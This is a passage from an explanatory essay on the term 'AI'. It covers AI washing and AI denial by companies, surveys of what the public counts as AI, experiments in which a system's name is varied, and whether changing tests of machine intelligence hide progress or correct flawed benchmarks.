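Firms with real products face pressure from shareholders, the advertising industry and the SEC. Fleischaker notes that shareholders filed several class actions over AI claims in 2026. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertisers, has objected to companies that market AI features before releasing them or stage demonstrations the product can't consistently match. Its decisions aren't legally binding. In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026).

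### How common is it?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2019 report by MMC Ventures. The firm reviewed the activities, focus and funding of 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries and found evidence that AI was material to what the company offered in about 60 percent of cases. Headlines turned this into the claim that 40 percent of Europe's AI start-ups don't use AI.

That goes beyond the finding. Failing to find evidence from outside a company doesn't show that the company has no AI, and a start-up that used AI in a minor role would also have failed MMC's test. The figure doesn't measure AI washing either, because in many cases an outside website, not the start-up, had applied the label. It is also out of date, because a start-up can now add a language model to its product by paying a supplier, which few could do in 2019.

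Recent studies compare what companies say with evidence of what they do. Li's covers 721 US public companies outside the technology sector that mentioned AI on an earnings call at least once between 2016 and mid-2024. For each company and quarter, Li computes a score for "AI talk" and another for "AI walk":

1. For each year, a program called Word2Vec learns from that year's earnings calls which terms appear in similar contexts. Li keeps the 100 terms closest to "AI", each with a similarity score.
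2. Li picks out the passages in managers' prepared remarks that contain these terms and has ChatGPT answer questions about them. A passage counts only if, according to ChatGPT, the company is currently investing in AI, isn't outsourcing the work and needs employees with AI skills for it.
3. Li multiplies the number of times each term occurs by its similarity score, adds up the results and divides by the length of the transcript.
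4. For the walk score, Li uses employees' online résumés to find the share of jobs whose descriptions contain at least one AI term from that year's dictionary.
5. Li puts both scores on a common scale, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

Before the last step, the formulas are

AI talk = 100 × (sum of similarity × occurrences) / total words

AI walk = 100 × AI-related jobs this quarter / all jobs with descriptions last quarter

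Suppose a company's 4,000-word presentation uses "machine learning" five times, with a similarity of 0.8, and "neural network" twice, with a similarity of 0.7. Its talk score is 100 × (4.0 + 1.4) / 4,000, or 0.135. If 30 of its 2,000 jobs mention an AI term, its walk score is 1.5.

Li then tested whether companies that had talked more about AI over the previous eight quarters employed more AI staff. They did, partly because large, well-funded firms do more of both. But a company that talked about AI more than its own average did not go on to employ more AI staff than its average. Before 2019, companies had tended to follow through on their talk.

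Li checked the scores against patents. Companies with higher walk scores went on to file more AI patents, which were also more valuable and more often cited, while those with higher talk scores filed slightly fewer. So the walk score seems to track invention. But most companies that use AI don't invent any, and several things could make the comparison between talk and walk misleading.

The walk score itself depends on whether people use AI terms to describe their jobs. It rises if data analysts start calling themselves AI specialists, and it misses people who do the same work under an older name. Nate would have got credit for its data scientists, although they never got the product to work. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* raises a related problem with the talk side, treating company text as a record of disclosed activity rather than of adoption.

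A company can also buy its AI, so a retailer that licenses a language model may need few specialists of its own. Li tries to exclude such cases, but this works only if managers mention the supplier and ChatGPT reads the passage correctly. Buying AI has become much easier since 2022, so the weaker connection in recent years may be partly due to more companies buying AI rather than to more exaggeration.

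The 2025 paper also has a timing problem. It counts only what companies say about their current AI projects, but tests those statements against later staffing. A company that built its AI team last year could describe it truthfully now without needing to expand it again. The poster describes AI talk as plans for the future, and later hiring is a fairer test of plans.

Li's results are good evidence that companies' talk about AI is a poor guide to their AI staffing, but they don't show how many companies are dishonest. The closest figure is the poster's count of 246 "AI washing incidents" between early 2016 and mid-2022, in which a company talked about AI and then made no AI hires for two years. That is a small number compared with the study's 20,135 quarterly observations, even though those run to 2024.

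A much higher figure comes from China. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, examined about 2,300 listed companies and classed 12.4 percent of the quarterly observations as AI washing. Their score multiplies the frequency of AI terms in a company's reports by a factor that rises when a vision-language model rates the company's charts and slides as exaggerated. An observation counts as AI washing if the score is in the top 30 percent for its industry and quarter and the company's investment over the next year is in the bottom half.

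A rule like this would flag some companies even if they were all honest. If talk and investment were unrelated, it would flag half of the top 30 percent, or 15 percent of observations. The actual figure, 12.4 percent, is lower, which suggests that the companies that talked most were slightly more likely than others to invest. The figure therefore mainly reflects where the cut-offs were set. The investment index also isn't specific to AI. It combines the share of a company's patents that are full invention patents, its spending on software and data assets, and the share of its pay that goes to research staff, so a chemicals company with strong research would score well.

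Wen and Guo compare their figure with 10.8 percent for US companies, which they credit to Li. The main text of Li's 2025 paper doesn't contain that number, and the poster's count of incidents is far lower.

In a second paper, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) train a detector for AI washing. They first pick candidates that are in the top quarter of their industry for AI talk and the bottom quarter for AI investment. They report 21,847 candidates among 88,412 observations, or 24.7 percent. But the rule can select at most 25 percent, so nearly every company in the top quarter for talk would have to be in the bottom quarter for investment. That is hard to believe, especially as their other paper found that companies that talk more about AI also invest somewhat more in it. A more useful number is the 1,247 observations, or 1.4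 percent, that they matched to AI-related disclosure violations confirmed by China's securities regulator. It is closer to a minimum, since regulators don't catch everyone.

None of these studies gives a reliable rate of AI washing. Any statistic on AI adoption that relies on companies' own statements has the same weakness. A better estimate would require auditing the products themselves.

### Denying that AI is there

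In AI denial, the reverse case, a company hides its use of AI. It may do so because customers distrust AI or because a law applies only to AI. It may also want to keep its use of AI secret from competitors, which *Caught up in the AI rat race* calls "AI hushing". That study measures washing and hushing by the difference between two rankings of the same firms. This method can show which firms tend to overstate their use of AI, but not whether overstatement is more common than understatement overall, because a firm can rise in a ranking only if others fall.

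The best-known dispute concerns UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, and nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. In a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families alleged that UnitedHealth used these predictions to override doctors and stop paying for elderly patients' care, and that it disciplined employees who deviated from the predictions. UnitedHealth replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps inform carers and families about what a patient may need. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed.

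Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla cite UnitedHealth as a plausible case of AI denial, but the company acknowledges that the tool exists and makes predictions. The disagreement is over what it means for a decision to use AI. If an employee signs every decision but may not depart from the prediction, the prediction effectively determines the outcome. The company can fairly say that its employees make the decisions if they often overrule the tool. Settling this requires records of how often staff departed from the tool's predictions and what happened to them when they did, which a definition of AI can't provide.

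Regulators have mostly pursued companies that make exaggerated claims about AI, but this may be changing. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC is also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, which could include understating it.

To find out which lie people mind more, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla ran an experiment with 401 Americans. Each participant imagined buying cover from a fictional health insurer that said either that it used AI or that it didn't. A few months later they fell ill, and the insurer paid less than they expected. They then learned whether it had in fact used AI to calculate their coverage. These are the average ratings, all on seven-point scales:

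| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to insurer | Likelihood of renewing | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it didn't use AI, and didn't | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Said it used AI, but didn't | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Said it didn't use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared each lie with the honest version of the same statement. Falsely denying the use of AI lowered attitudes by 1.27 points, a large effect. Falsely claiming to use AI lowered them by 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. They concluded that people feel more betrayed by hidden AI than by false claims of AI, perhaps because people have come to expect hype. They also concluded that regulators should treat denial, like overclaiming, as deception.

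But each comparison changes both whether the insurer used AI and whether it lied. Participants disliked the combination of AI and health insurance, since the honest insurer that used AI scored 0.90 points below the honest one that didn't. If that gap was entirely a reaction to the use of AI, it accounts for 0.90 of the 1.27-point drop for denying AI use and leaves only 0.37 for the lie. The insurer that falsely claimed to use AI scored 0.95 below the honest insurer without it, and the lie would account for all of that, making overclaiming worse than denial.

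If participants were instead reacting to the claim to use AI, the original conclusion holds, with penalties of 1.27 for denial and 0.05 for overclaiming. They could also have been reacting to any mix of the two. If the effects simply add up, overclaiming is the worse lie when the use of AI accounts for more than about two thirds of the 0.90. Adjusting for participants' earlier opinions of AI, as Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla did, doesn't resolve this, because the scenario itself gave participants a reason to resent AI. Adding two groups whose insurer said nothing about AI would resolve it, by showing how much people mind the use of AI when nobody has lied.

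## Does the word AI change how people judge risk?

Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking of a chatbot, a robot from a film or the software that turned down their loan application. Pollsters rarely ask which. Experiments that change only a system's name show that the name can affect how much people trust the system and how fair they think it is, at least for some tasks. Hardly any of these experiments measure how dangerous people think the system is.

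### What people count as AI

Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, report on six multiple-choice questions that Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, put to 11,004 American adults in December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Each question listed one use of AI, three things that don't use it, and "not sure". These are the shares who picked the right answer:

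| Use of AI | Share who identified it |
|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% |
| Chatbots that answer customers' questions | 65% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% |
| Security cameras that spot an unrecognised person | 62% |
| Playlist recommendations | 57% |
| Sorting email as spam | 51% |

Only 30 percent answered all six questions correctly, and even that probably overstates people's awareness of AI because the questions were multiple choice. The wrong answers to the email question were marking a message as read, scheduling one for later and sorting by date. Someone who had never thought of a spam filter as AI could still see that it was the best candidate.

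For *General attitudes toward AI*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe showed 2,000 Americans ten products in 2018, all of which use AI or machine learning, and asked them to tick the ones that use AI. A majority ticked social robots (64 percent), virtual assistants (63 percent), driverless cars (56 percent), smart speakers (55 percent) and autonomous drones (54 percent), all of which talk or move by themselves. Fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon.

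That question was also an experiment, because each respondent saw one term chosen at random from "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics". For nine of the ten products, the term affected how many people ticked the product, according to the study's *Additional data analysis results*. People asked about "automation" ticked about one more product than people asked about "AI", after adjustment for time spent on the survey. So some people who accept that a product is automated don't think of it as AI.

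Zhang and Dafoe offer three explanations for the low numbers. The first is that some respondents weren't paying attention. This must be part of the explanation, since only 62 percent of those asked about robotics ticked "social robots". The second is that respondents didn't know how the products work. The third is the AI effect, but a single survey can't show that people once called Google Search AI and then stopped. The rise for recommendations, from a minority in 2018 to 64 percent in 2022, doesn't show that awareness grew either, because the question was asked so differently in the two surveys.

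Gallup (2025) found an even larger gap. In late 2024 it asked 3,975 American adults whether they had used a product with AI in the past week, and 36 percent said they had. It also asked about six common kinds of product, including navigation, streaming and weather apps (beSpacific, *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*), and 99 percent had used at least one. Gallup concluded that almost two thirds of Americans use AI without knowing it.

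"Unaware" is a strong word for these people, because Gallup's figure combines those who don't know what is in their apps with those who know and wouldn't call it AI. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025) quotes Gallup's definition of AI, "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Someone could know how a weather app works and still say it doesn't fit this definition, because forecasters have long relied on computer simulations of the atmosphere that no human could carry out.

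A survey that counts more features as AI will find more people who use AI without knowing it. El.kz's *Nine in 10 Americans use AI on their phone* (2026) describes a 2026 survey of 2,000 adults commissioned by Samsung, which sells phones with AI features. About half said they didn't use AI on their phone, but 86 percent used something on Samsung's list every day. The list included autocorrect, weather alerts and automatic screen brightness. A phone can adjust its brightness with a light sensor and a simple rule, so some of the people who said they didn't use AI may have had a more accurate definition of it than the survey.

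Pollsters can avoid the problem by describing the feature they are asking about. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) told vacuum cleaner owners that some models use AI to map a room and recognise objects in their path, then asked whether theirs did. Fourteen percent said yes. Owners could answer without deciding whether a robot vacuum is AI, a question that divided even the researchers in Krafft's survey.

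The same survey asked 5,119 adults, for the first time, what they think of first when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). Another 8 percent named robots or science fiction, 7 percent images and videos, and 6 percent generative AI or language models. Search engines were named by 3 percent, although 60 percent of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. Pew's full list of answers has no category for recommendations or fraud detection, though these may be among the 16 percent of answers classed as "other".

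Many people who fear AI probably don't count some of the systems that affect them every day as AI, given the low scores for search and recommendations in 2018. Suppose a bank's fraud-detection system wrongly freezes a customer's card. He may tell a pollster that AI worries him but be thinking of chatbots, not the frozen card. If he complains about the bank's "computer", a survey about AI won't record his complaint. None of the surveys above asked whether people count fraud detection as AI, so the number of customers like him is unknown.

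People who recognise more of these systems are less worried, on average. Among those who got all six of the 2022 questions right, Kennedy and colleagues found that 31 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 21 percent were more excited than concerned. Among those who got two or fewer right, the figures were 42 and 12 percent. People with high scores also had more education and higher incomes, and either could explain the difference, so teaching people to recognise these systems might not make them less worried.

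### One system under several names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on whether the choice of term changes people's perceptions. The participants were paid online volunteers, most of them British. In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated whatever it brought to mind on six properties, without being told about any particular system. "Artificial intelligence" sounded less familiar, less controllable and more humanlike than "computer program", and more capable than "algorithm", "automated system" or "machine learning".

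The term accounted for 44 percent of the variation in ratings of familiarity, 36 percent for tangibility (how clearly people could picture the thing), and 11 to 18 percent for each of the other four properties. These results show what people associate with each word, but they don't show that people judge the same system differently under different names, because a robot and a statistical model are different things.

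The same people then rated how well the thing they had been asked about would do 13 tasks, from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better than a human). The term made no detectable difference to these ratings. Every term's average was within 0.14 points of that for "artificial intelligence", whereas ratings for diagnosing mental illness were 1.73 points below those for identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suspect that comparing every term with a human led people to treat them all as "not a human".

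The second experiment did hold the system constant. It had 622 participants, who read about an employee called Chris. In one version a system in a factory assigns him to check a machine part, using data on how often parts have worn out. In the other, a system in a call centre rates his performance from the content and tone of his calls. The text called the system "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm", an "automated system", a "computer program", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model", or replaced it with a human manager. Each participant read about one task and one decision-maker, then rated fairness and trust on seven-point scales. The average ratings for the different terms fell within these ranges:

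| Task | Fairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Chris's performance | 3.00 to 4.05 | 2.48 to 3.67 |
| Assigning him maintenance work | 5.56 to 5.91 | 4.60 to 5.28 |

Changing the name shifted average scores by up to a point or slightly more when the task was rating performance. When the task was assigning maintenance work, it changed fairness ratings by at most 0.35 points and trust ratings by at most 0.68. The task mattered more than the name, since even the least trusted term for assigning work scored higher on trust than the most trusted term for rating performance. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people pay more attention to the name when they already doubt that a machine should be doing the job.

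Participants trusted an "algorithm", a "sophisticated statistical model" and a "robot" more than "artificial intelligence", and considered the first two fairer. The paper describes these as overall effects, but the figures apply only to the performance rating task, because the regression used that task as the baseline and let the effect of each term vary by task. When the task was assigning work, "sophisticated statistical model" had the lowest scores for both fairness and trust. The name had no detectable effect on a longer, seven-item measure of whether the procedure was just. Only about 44 people read each version, so the order of the terms could easily change if someone repeated the study.

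The experiment also repeated part of an earlier one by Lee, who called the system an "algorithm" and found that people trusted it to assign work about as much as they trusted a manager. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms, people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. They concluded that the choice of term could decide whether a study confirms Lee's finding. However, one of those four terms was "algorithm", Lee's term, so wording can't explain why their result for it differed from Lee's.

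"AI" isn't always the less popular name. Langer and colleagues point to a study of university admissions in which participants preferred an "AI technology" to human decision-makers, while Lee's participants preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring. The two studies differ in more than the name, a common problem in this research. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), researchers often use "algorithm" as a broad synonym for systems as different as chatbots, expert systems and forecasting tools. Pooling their results makes it hard to tell whether people were reacting to the name or the system.

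Zhang and Dafoe also tested the effect of wording on a policy question. They asked whether AI, robots, or AI and robots "require careful management", giving each respondent one version at random. Across the three versions, 82 percent agreed, and the wording made no detectable difference. But agreement was so high that there was little room for any version to score higher. The experiment also compared AI only with robots, which many people find equally futuristic, and not with ordinary software.

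### Sham AI and smart televisions

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, that tested whether believing in AI support can work like a sham medical treatment, which sometimes makes patients feel better because they expect it to. Participants solved word puzzles, sometimes believing that an AI was adapting the interface to help them. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone. People who believed they had AI support expected to do better, and still thought they had afterwards. Those with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this correlation doesn't show that the sham AI improved anyone's score.

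Describing the AI negatively didn't remove the effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) gave people a task of telling letters apart. They told some participants that an AI would improve their performance and others that it would worsen it, but again there was no AI. Both groups had high expectations, and participants gathered information faster when they thought an AI was present. Negative descriptions also failed to lower expectations in a replication by the same team.

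Both papers compare a sham AI with no system at all, so they can't separate the effect of the word "AI" from the effect of believing one is getting help. A third group, given the same sham system under the name "adaptive software", would show whether the word "AI" has a placebo effect of its own. If people do discount warnings about AI, they might rely on a system even after reading that it makes mistakes. That would matter for safety, although participants in these experiments had nothing to lose by ignoring the warning.

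*Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology in product and service descriptions on purchase intentions* (Cicek, Gursoy and Lu, 2024) describes an experiment in which two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one mentioned artificial intelligence. People who read the version with AI were less willing to buy the television. The researchers attribute this to lower emotional trust, and they found a stronger effect for products and services that people consider risky.

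If this holds in shops, firms that add the label to please investors may lose some customers. But willingness to buy in a survey is a weak guide to what people buy. The experiment also differs from Langer's, which gave one system several names. Adding "AI" to a description of a television may suggest that it has an extra component, such as one that records what people watch. Participants could reasonably object to that component without having strong feelings about the word.

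### Distrust is not the same as perceived risk

A perceived risk is a belief about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It can differ from how much someone trusts or likes a technology, or how fair they think it is. Someone may think it unfair for software to rate an employee's phone calls but not expect it to harm the employee. Someone else may enjoy using a chatbot and trust its answers, yet think AI will put millions of people out of work.

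Neither the experiments above nor Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's experiment with the health insurer measured whether the name changes perceived risk. In the television study, risk was a feature of the product that made the label matter more, not an effect of the label.

In Langer's first experiment, "artificial intelligence" sounded less controllable to people than "computer program", which is the best hint that the name could affect perceived risk. Psychologists who study hazards, such as Paul Slovic, have found that people tend to judge a hazard as riskier when they feel it is beyond control. It is reasonable to expect that calling a system "artificial intelligence" would also make it seem riskier, but researchers would have to ask people about risk to find out.

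The 2018 survey shows how much these measures can differ. Before defining AI, Zhang and Dafoe asked people how likely various global dangers were within ten years and how severe their impact would be. On average, respondents gave "harmful consequences of AI" a 45 percent chance, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of 15 dangers. They rated its impact at 2.29, between "moderate" (2) and "severe" (3), and only the failure to address climate change scored lower. Yet more than eight in ten people in the same survey wanted AI or robots carefully managed, so that answer would have been a misleading measure of fear.

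More recent work treats risk separately. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026), for example, distinguishes how helpful, risky and fair people consider automated decisions in medicine. It suggests that regular chatbot users may see less risk because they know better what such systems can do, but warns against expecting familiarity with AI to remove concerns about its risks. A similar questionnaire that randomly varied the label would show whether the word AI changes how people judge risk, which existing experiments leave open.

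### What a rise in concern can mean

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the full series:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
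| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change happened in the first eight months after ChatGPT came out. Pew changed the survey twice, but both changes fall outside that period. The 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a definition, and since mid-2024 Pew has interviewed some people by telephone. Between December 2022 and summer 2023, the question stayed the same and all the interviews took place online, so the 14-point jump reflects different answers to the same question.

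They may still have been answering about different things. Suppose everyone pictures either a robot or a chatbot when they hear "AI". The share of people who are concerned is then

concerned = (share picturing robots × concern about robots) + (share picturing chatbots × concern about chatbots)

Two quite different changes, with invented numbers, produce the same rise from 36 to 54 percent:

| Invented case | Picture robots | Of these, concerned | Picture chatbots | Of these, concerned | Concerned overall |
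|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 80% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| Only the picture changes | 20% | 30% | 80% | 60% | 54% |
| Only attitudes change | 80% | 50% | 20% | 70% | 54% |

The bias can also go the other way. If robots worry people more than chatbots do, overall concern would fall as people came to use "AI" to mean chatbots rather than robots. It could therefore stay flat even while concern about both was growing, so the steady figures since 2023 don't prove that attitudes have been steady.

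There is some evidence that people's impressions of AI have changed. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 responses over 12 months to study the metaphors Americans use for AI. During that time, AI came to seem 34 percent more human-like and 41 percent warmer. These impressions and the metaphors together explained about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. Concern and liking need separate survey questions, since someone can find AI warmer and still worry about how it will develop.

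The word's changing meaning may also affect how often people think they interact with AI. In December 2022, 27 percent of adults said they did so at least several times a day. According to Pew's published series, the figure fell to about 22 percent by February 2024, then rose to 36 percent in February 2026. It is very unlikely that people encountered less AI in early 2024 than before chatbots became popular. Perhaps "AI" had come to mean chatbots, and people stopped counting their playlists and spam filters. But the 2022 respondents had just read that AI learns tasks such as "recognizing speech or pictures", which may have reminded them of older systems. Pew's series for the question containing this definition does not include the 2024 survey, so those respondents may not have seen it.

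We mostly have to guess what people pictured as AI in 2018. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents ticked social robots and virtual assistants more often than anything else on a list, but that doesn't show they would have thought of robots first. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, found that "futuristic" was one of four main themes in how people felt about AI. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review, noted that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI as humanlike. These findings fit a public that pictured robots, but nobody seems to have asked a comparable sample at the time the question Pew asked in 2026.

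A change in what people picture when they hear "AI" probably doesn't explain everything, because AI systems also became far more capable over these years, which gave people good reason to revise their views. Answers to questions about specific harms depend less on what the word brings to mind. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, while general concern barely changed. This expectation is about how likely a harm is, so it is closer to perceived risk than the balance of excitement and concern is. However, the answers don't show which systems people expect to take the jobs.

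### A survey that could tell the difference

A better survey would fix the object as well as the question. The same organisation would run it every year, with the following steps:

1. Assign respondents at random to three groups. The first hears only the word "AI". The second reads short descriptions of particular systems, such as a chatbot, a shopping recommender and a bank's fraud detector, which the text calls AI. The third reads the same descriptions without the word "AI".
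2. Ask everyone how likely it is that the technology will seriously harm someone like them within five years, what the harm would be and how bad. Ask about trust, fairness and liking separately.
3. Ask people who heard only "AI" what they had in mind. This comes after the risk questions so that it doesn't influence the answers.
4. Finally, ask everyone whether they have used or dealt with each system and whether they think it uses AI. The questionnaire for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, already includes both kinds of question.

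The effect of the word is the difference between people's answers to the same descriptions with and without the label "AI". If concern rises among people who never saw the word, attitudes to the described systems have changed. If it rises only among people who heard "AI" with no description, the most likely reason is that they now picture something else, which their answers about what they had in mind can confirm. Sorting people by what they picture would not be enough on its own, because someone who is already anxious about AI may be more likely to think of *The Terminator*.

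Each description, including what the system can do, has to stay the same from year to year. A chatbot that answers questions and one that operates a computer on its own pose different risks, so the second should get a new description while the first stays in the survey. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe's question on support for developing AI came close to this by giving a definition followed by five applications chosen at random from a list. Random examples make it possible to test whether the choice of examples affects the answers, but every version of the question used the word AI.

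A simpler option is to define the term and track one kind of product. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, does this in its monthly survey of AI use by telling people at the start that "AI service" means consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude. This keeps robots and spam filters out of the answers, but the survey doesn't measure how people view the systems it leaves out.

Existing polls are large enough for the full version. If a sample the size of Pew's from February 2026 were split into three groups, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be about four percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a change like the 14-point jump of 2023, but detecting a label effect of two or three points would require a larger sample or several years of data. New surveys can't show what people had in mind in 2018 or 2022, but their results can be compared with the answers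 from February 2026.

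## Do changing standards for intelligence hide progress or correct bad tests?

Many people once expected that a machine that could beat the world chess champion would be intelligent in other ways too. After Deep Blue won in 1997, chess lost most of its standing as a test of intelligence. One reading of such a change is that critics are moving the goalposts. They find a reason to discount each success, so they underrate how far machines have come. The other reading is that people were right to drop the test, because a machine passed it without the general ability it was meant to reveal. Psychologists would say that the test lacked construct validity, which is how far a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

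Both readings fit the AI effect, so that term can't decide between them. Three questions help:

1. Did critics state the new criterion before a machine met the old one? A criterion stated afterwards can still be right, because people sometimes learn what a test measures only by seeing what passes it. But it deserves more suspicion, since there is nearly always something machines can't do yet.
2. Does the skill transfer? If the system that passed can also do the other things that people with that skill can do, the test measured more than one trick.
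3. Would people meet the new criterion? If most people would fail it and nobody doubts their intelligence, it is too strict to be a test of intelligence.

These questions concern what passing a test shows about general ability. Whether machines got better at the task itself is a separate question, and someone who drops a test for good reasons can still fail to acknowledge the improvement.

### Chess and the Turing test

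In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted more specifically that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could only play chess, so giving up chess as a test of general intelligence was a correction.

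Chess had seemed a reasonable test of intelligence because people who play it well can also hold a conversation and find their way to a tournament. A machine can play chess well without those other abilities, so a test that is informative about people can be misleading when applied to machines. Psychologists have studied how strongly human abilities correlate for a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about general intelligence in machines has largely ignored their work.

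Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also argue, more broadly, that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so a correct answer doesn't show which process produced it. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen, yet nobody concluded that pigeons reason as people do.

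The Turing test is a harder case. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70 percent chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at an event in London by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, a role that excused its odd English.

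In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, reported a much stronger result. After five-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. The model was told to play a particular kind of character, and without that instruction the figure fell to 36 percent. Judges picked ELIZA, the scripted chatbot from 1966, 23 percent of the time.

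Four other academics at the university were debating machine intelligence around the same time, according to Erika Johnson's article for the university. Their debate led to a comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which argues that Turing would have accepted today's systems as intelligent. It concludes that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. It also compares doubters to people who defend a failing theory by always predicting failure just beyond the latest success.

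Quattrociocchi and his co-authors reply that systems have passed the Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. The philosopher John Searle raised a similar objection in 1980, decades before any program could hold a convincing conversation, when he argued that a program could do so without understanding any of it. ELIZA's 23 percent also suggests that five minutes is too short for many judges, so no longer treating the five-minute test as proof of intelligence looks like a correction.

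The evidence on transfer favours Chen and colleagues. Goostman could only chat, whereas a modern language model can also write software and translate a contract. Dismissing the model's conversation as a trick does not explain its other abilities.

Critics have a weaker case when they ask for evidence of the process behind an answer, because people aren't usually held to that standard. A teacher marks an essay without knowing how the student's brain produced it. One reply is that the teacher knows the student has the same kind of mind as everyone else, but can't assume this about a machine. An experiment by Quattrociocchi and colleagues on judging the reliability of news sources gives critics better evidence. Models often gave the same final ratings as people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently. Critics can fairly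 expect machines to be less confident when evidence is thin, because people can do this, and a later model could too.

### Who moved the definition of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In the dispute in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues think sceptics keep raising the standard for AGI, while their critics think enthusiasts have lowered it by accepting benchmark scores, or the ability to do a share of economically useful work, in place of flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

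The critics cite a 2007 definition as their original standard. In it, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition long predates today's systems, so it wasn't designed to exclude them. But it treats intelligence as a matter of degree and sets no threshold, so it can't show whether AGI has arrived. When the critics call current systems too brittle, they are applying a threshold of their own.

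In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) doubt that there was ever a fixed standard for AGI. They say the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the finances or ideology of the people using them. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition. By contrast, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes AGI as a technical term whose meaning has drifted.

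*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to Chen and colleagues, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Someone could agree that a chatbot, like an ordinary person, has general intelligence and still deny that it is the "AGI" that AI companies have promised investors.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is a serious attempt at a standard that people can check. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points and tested with tasks adapted from tests for people. A total of 100 means AGI.

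| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
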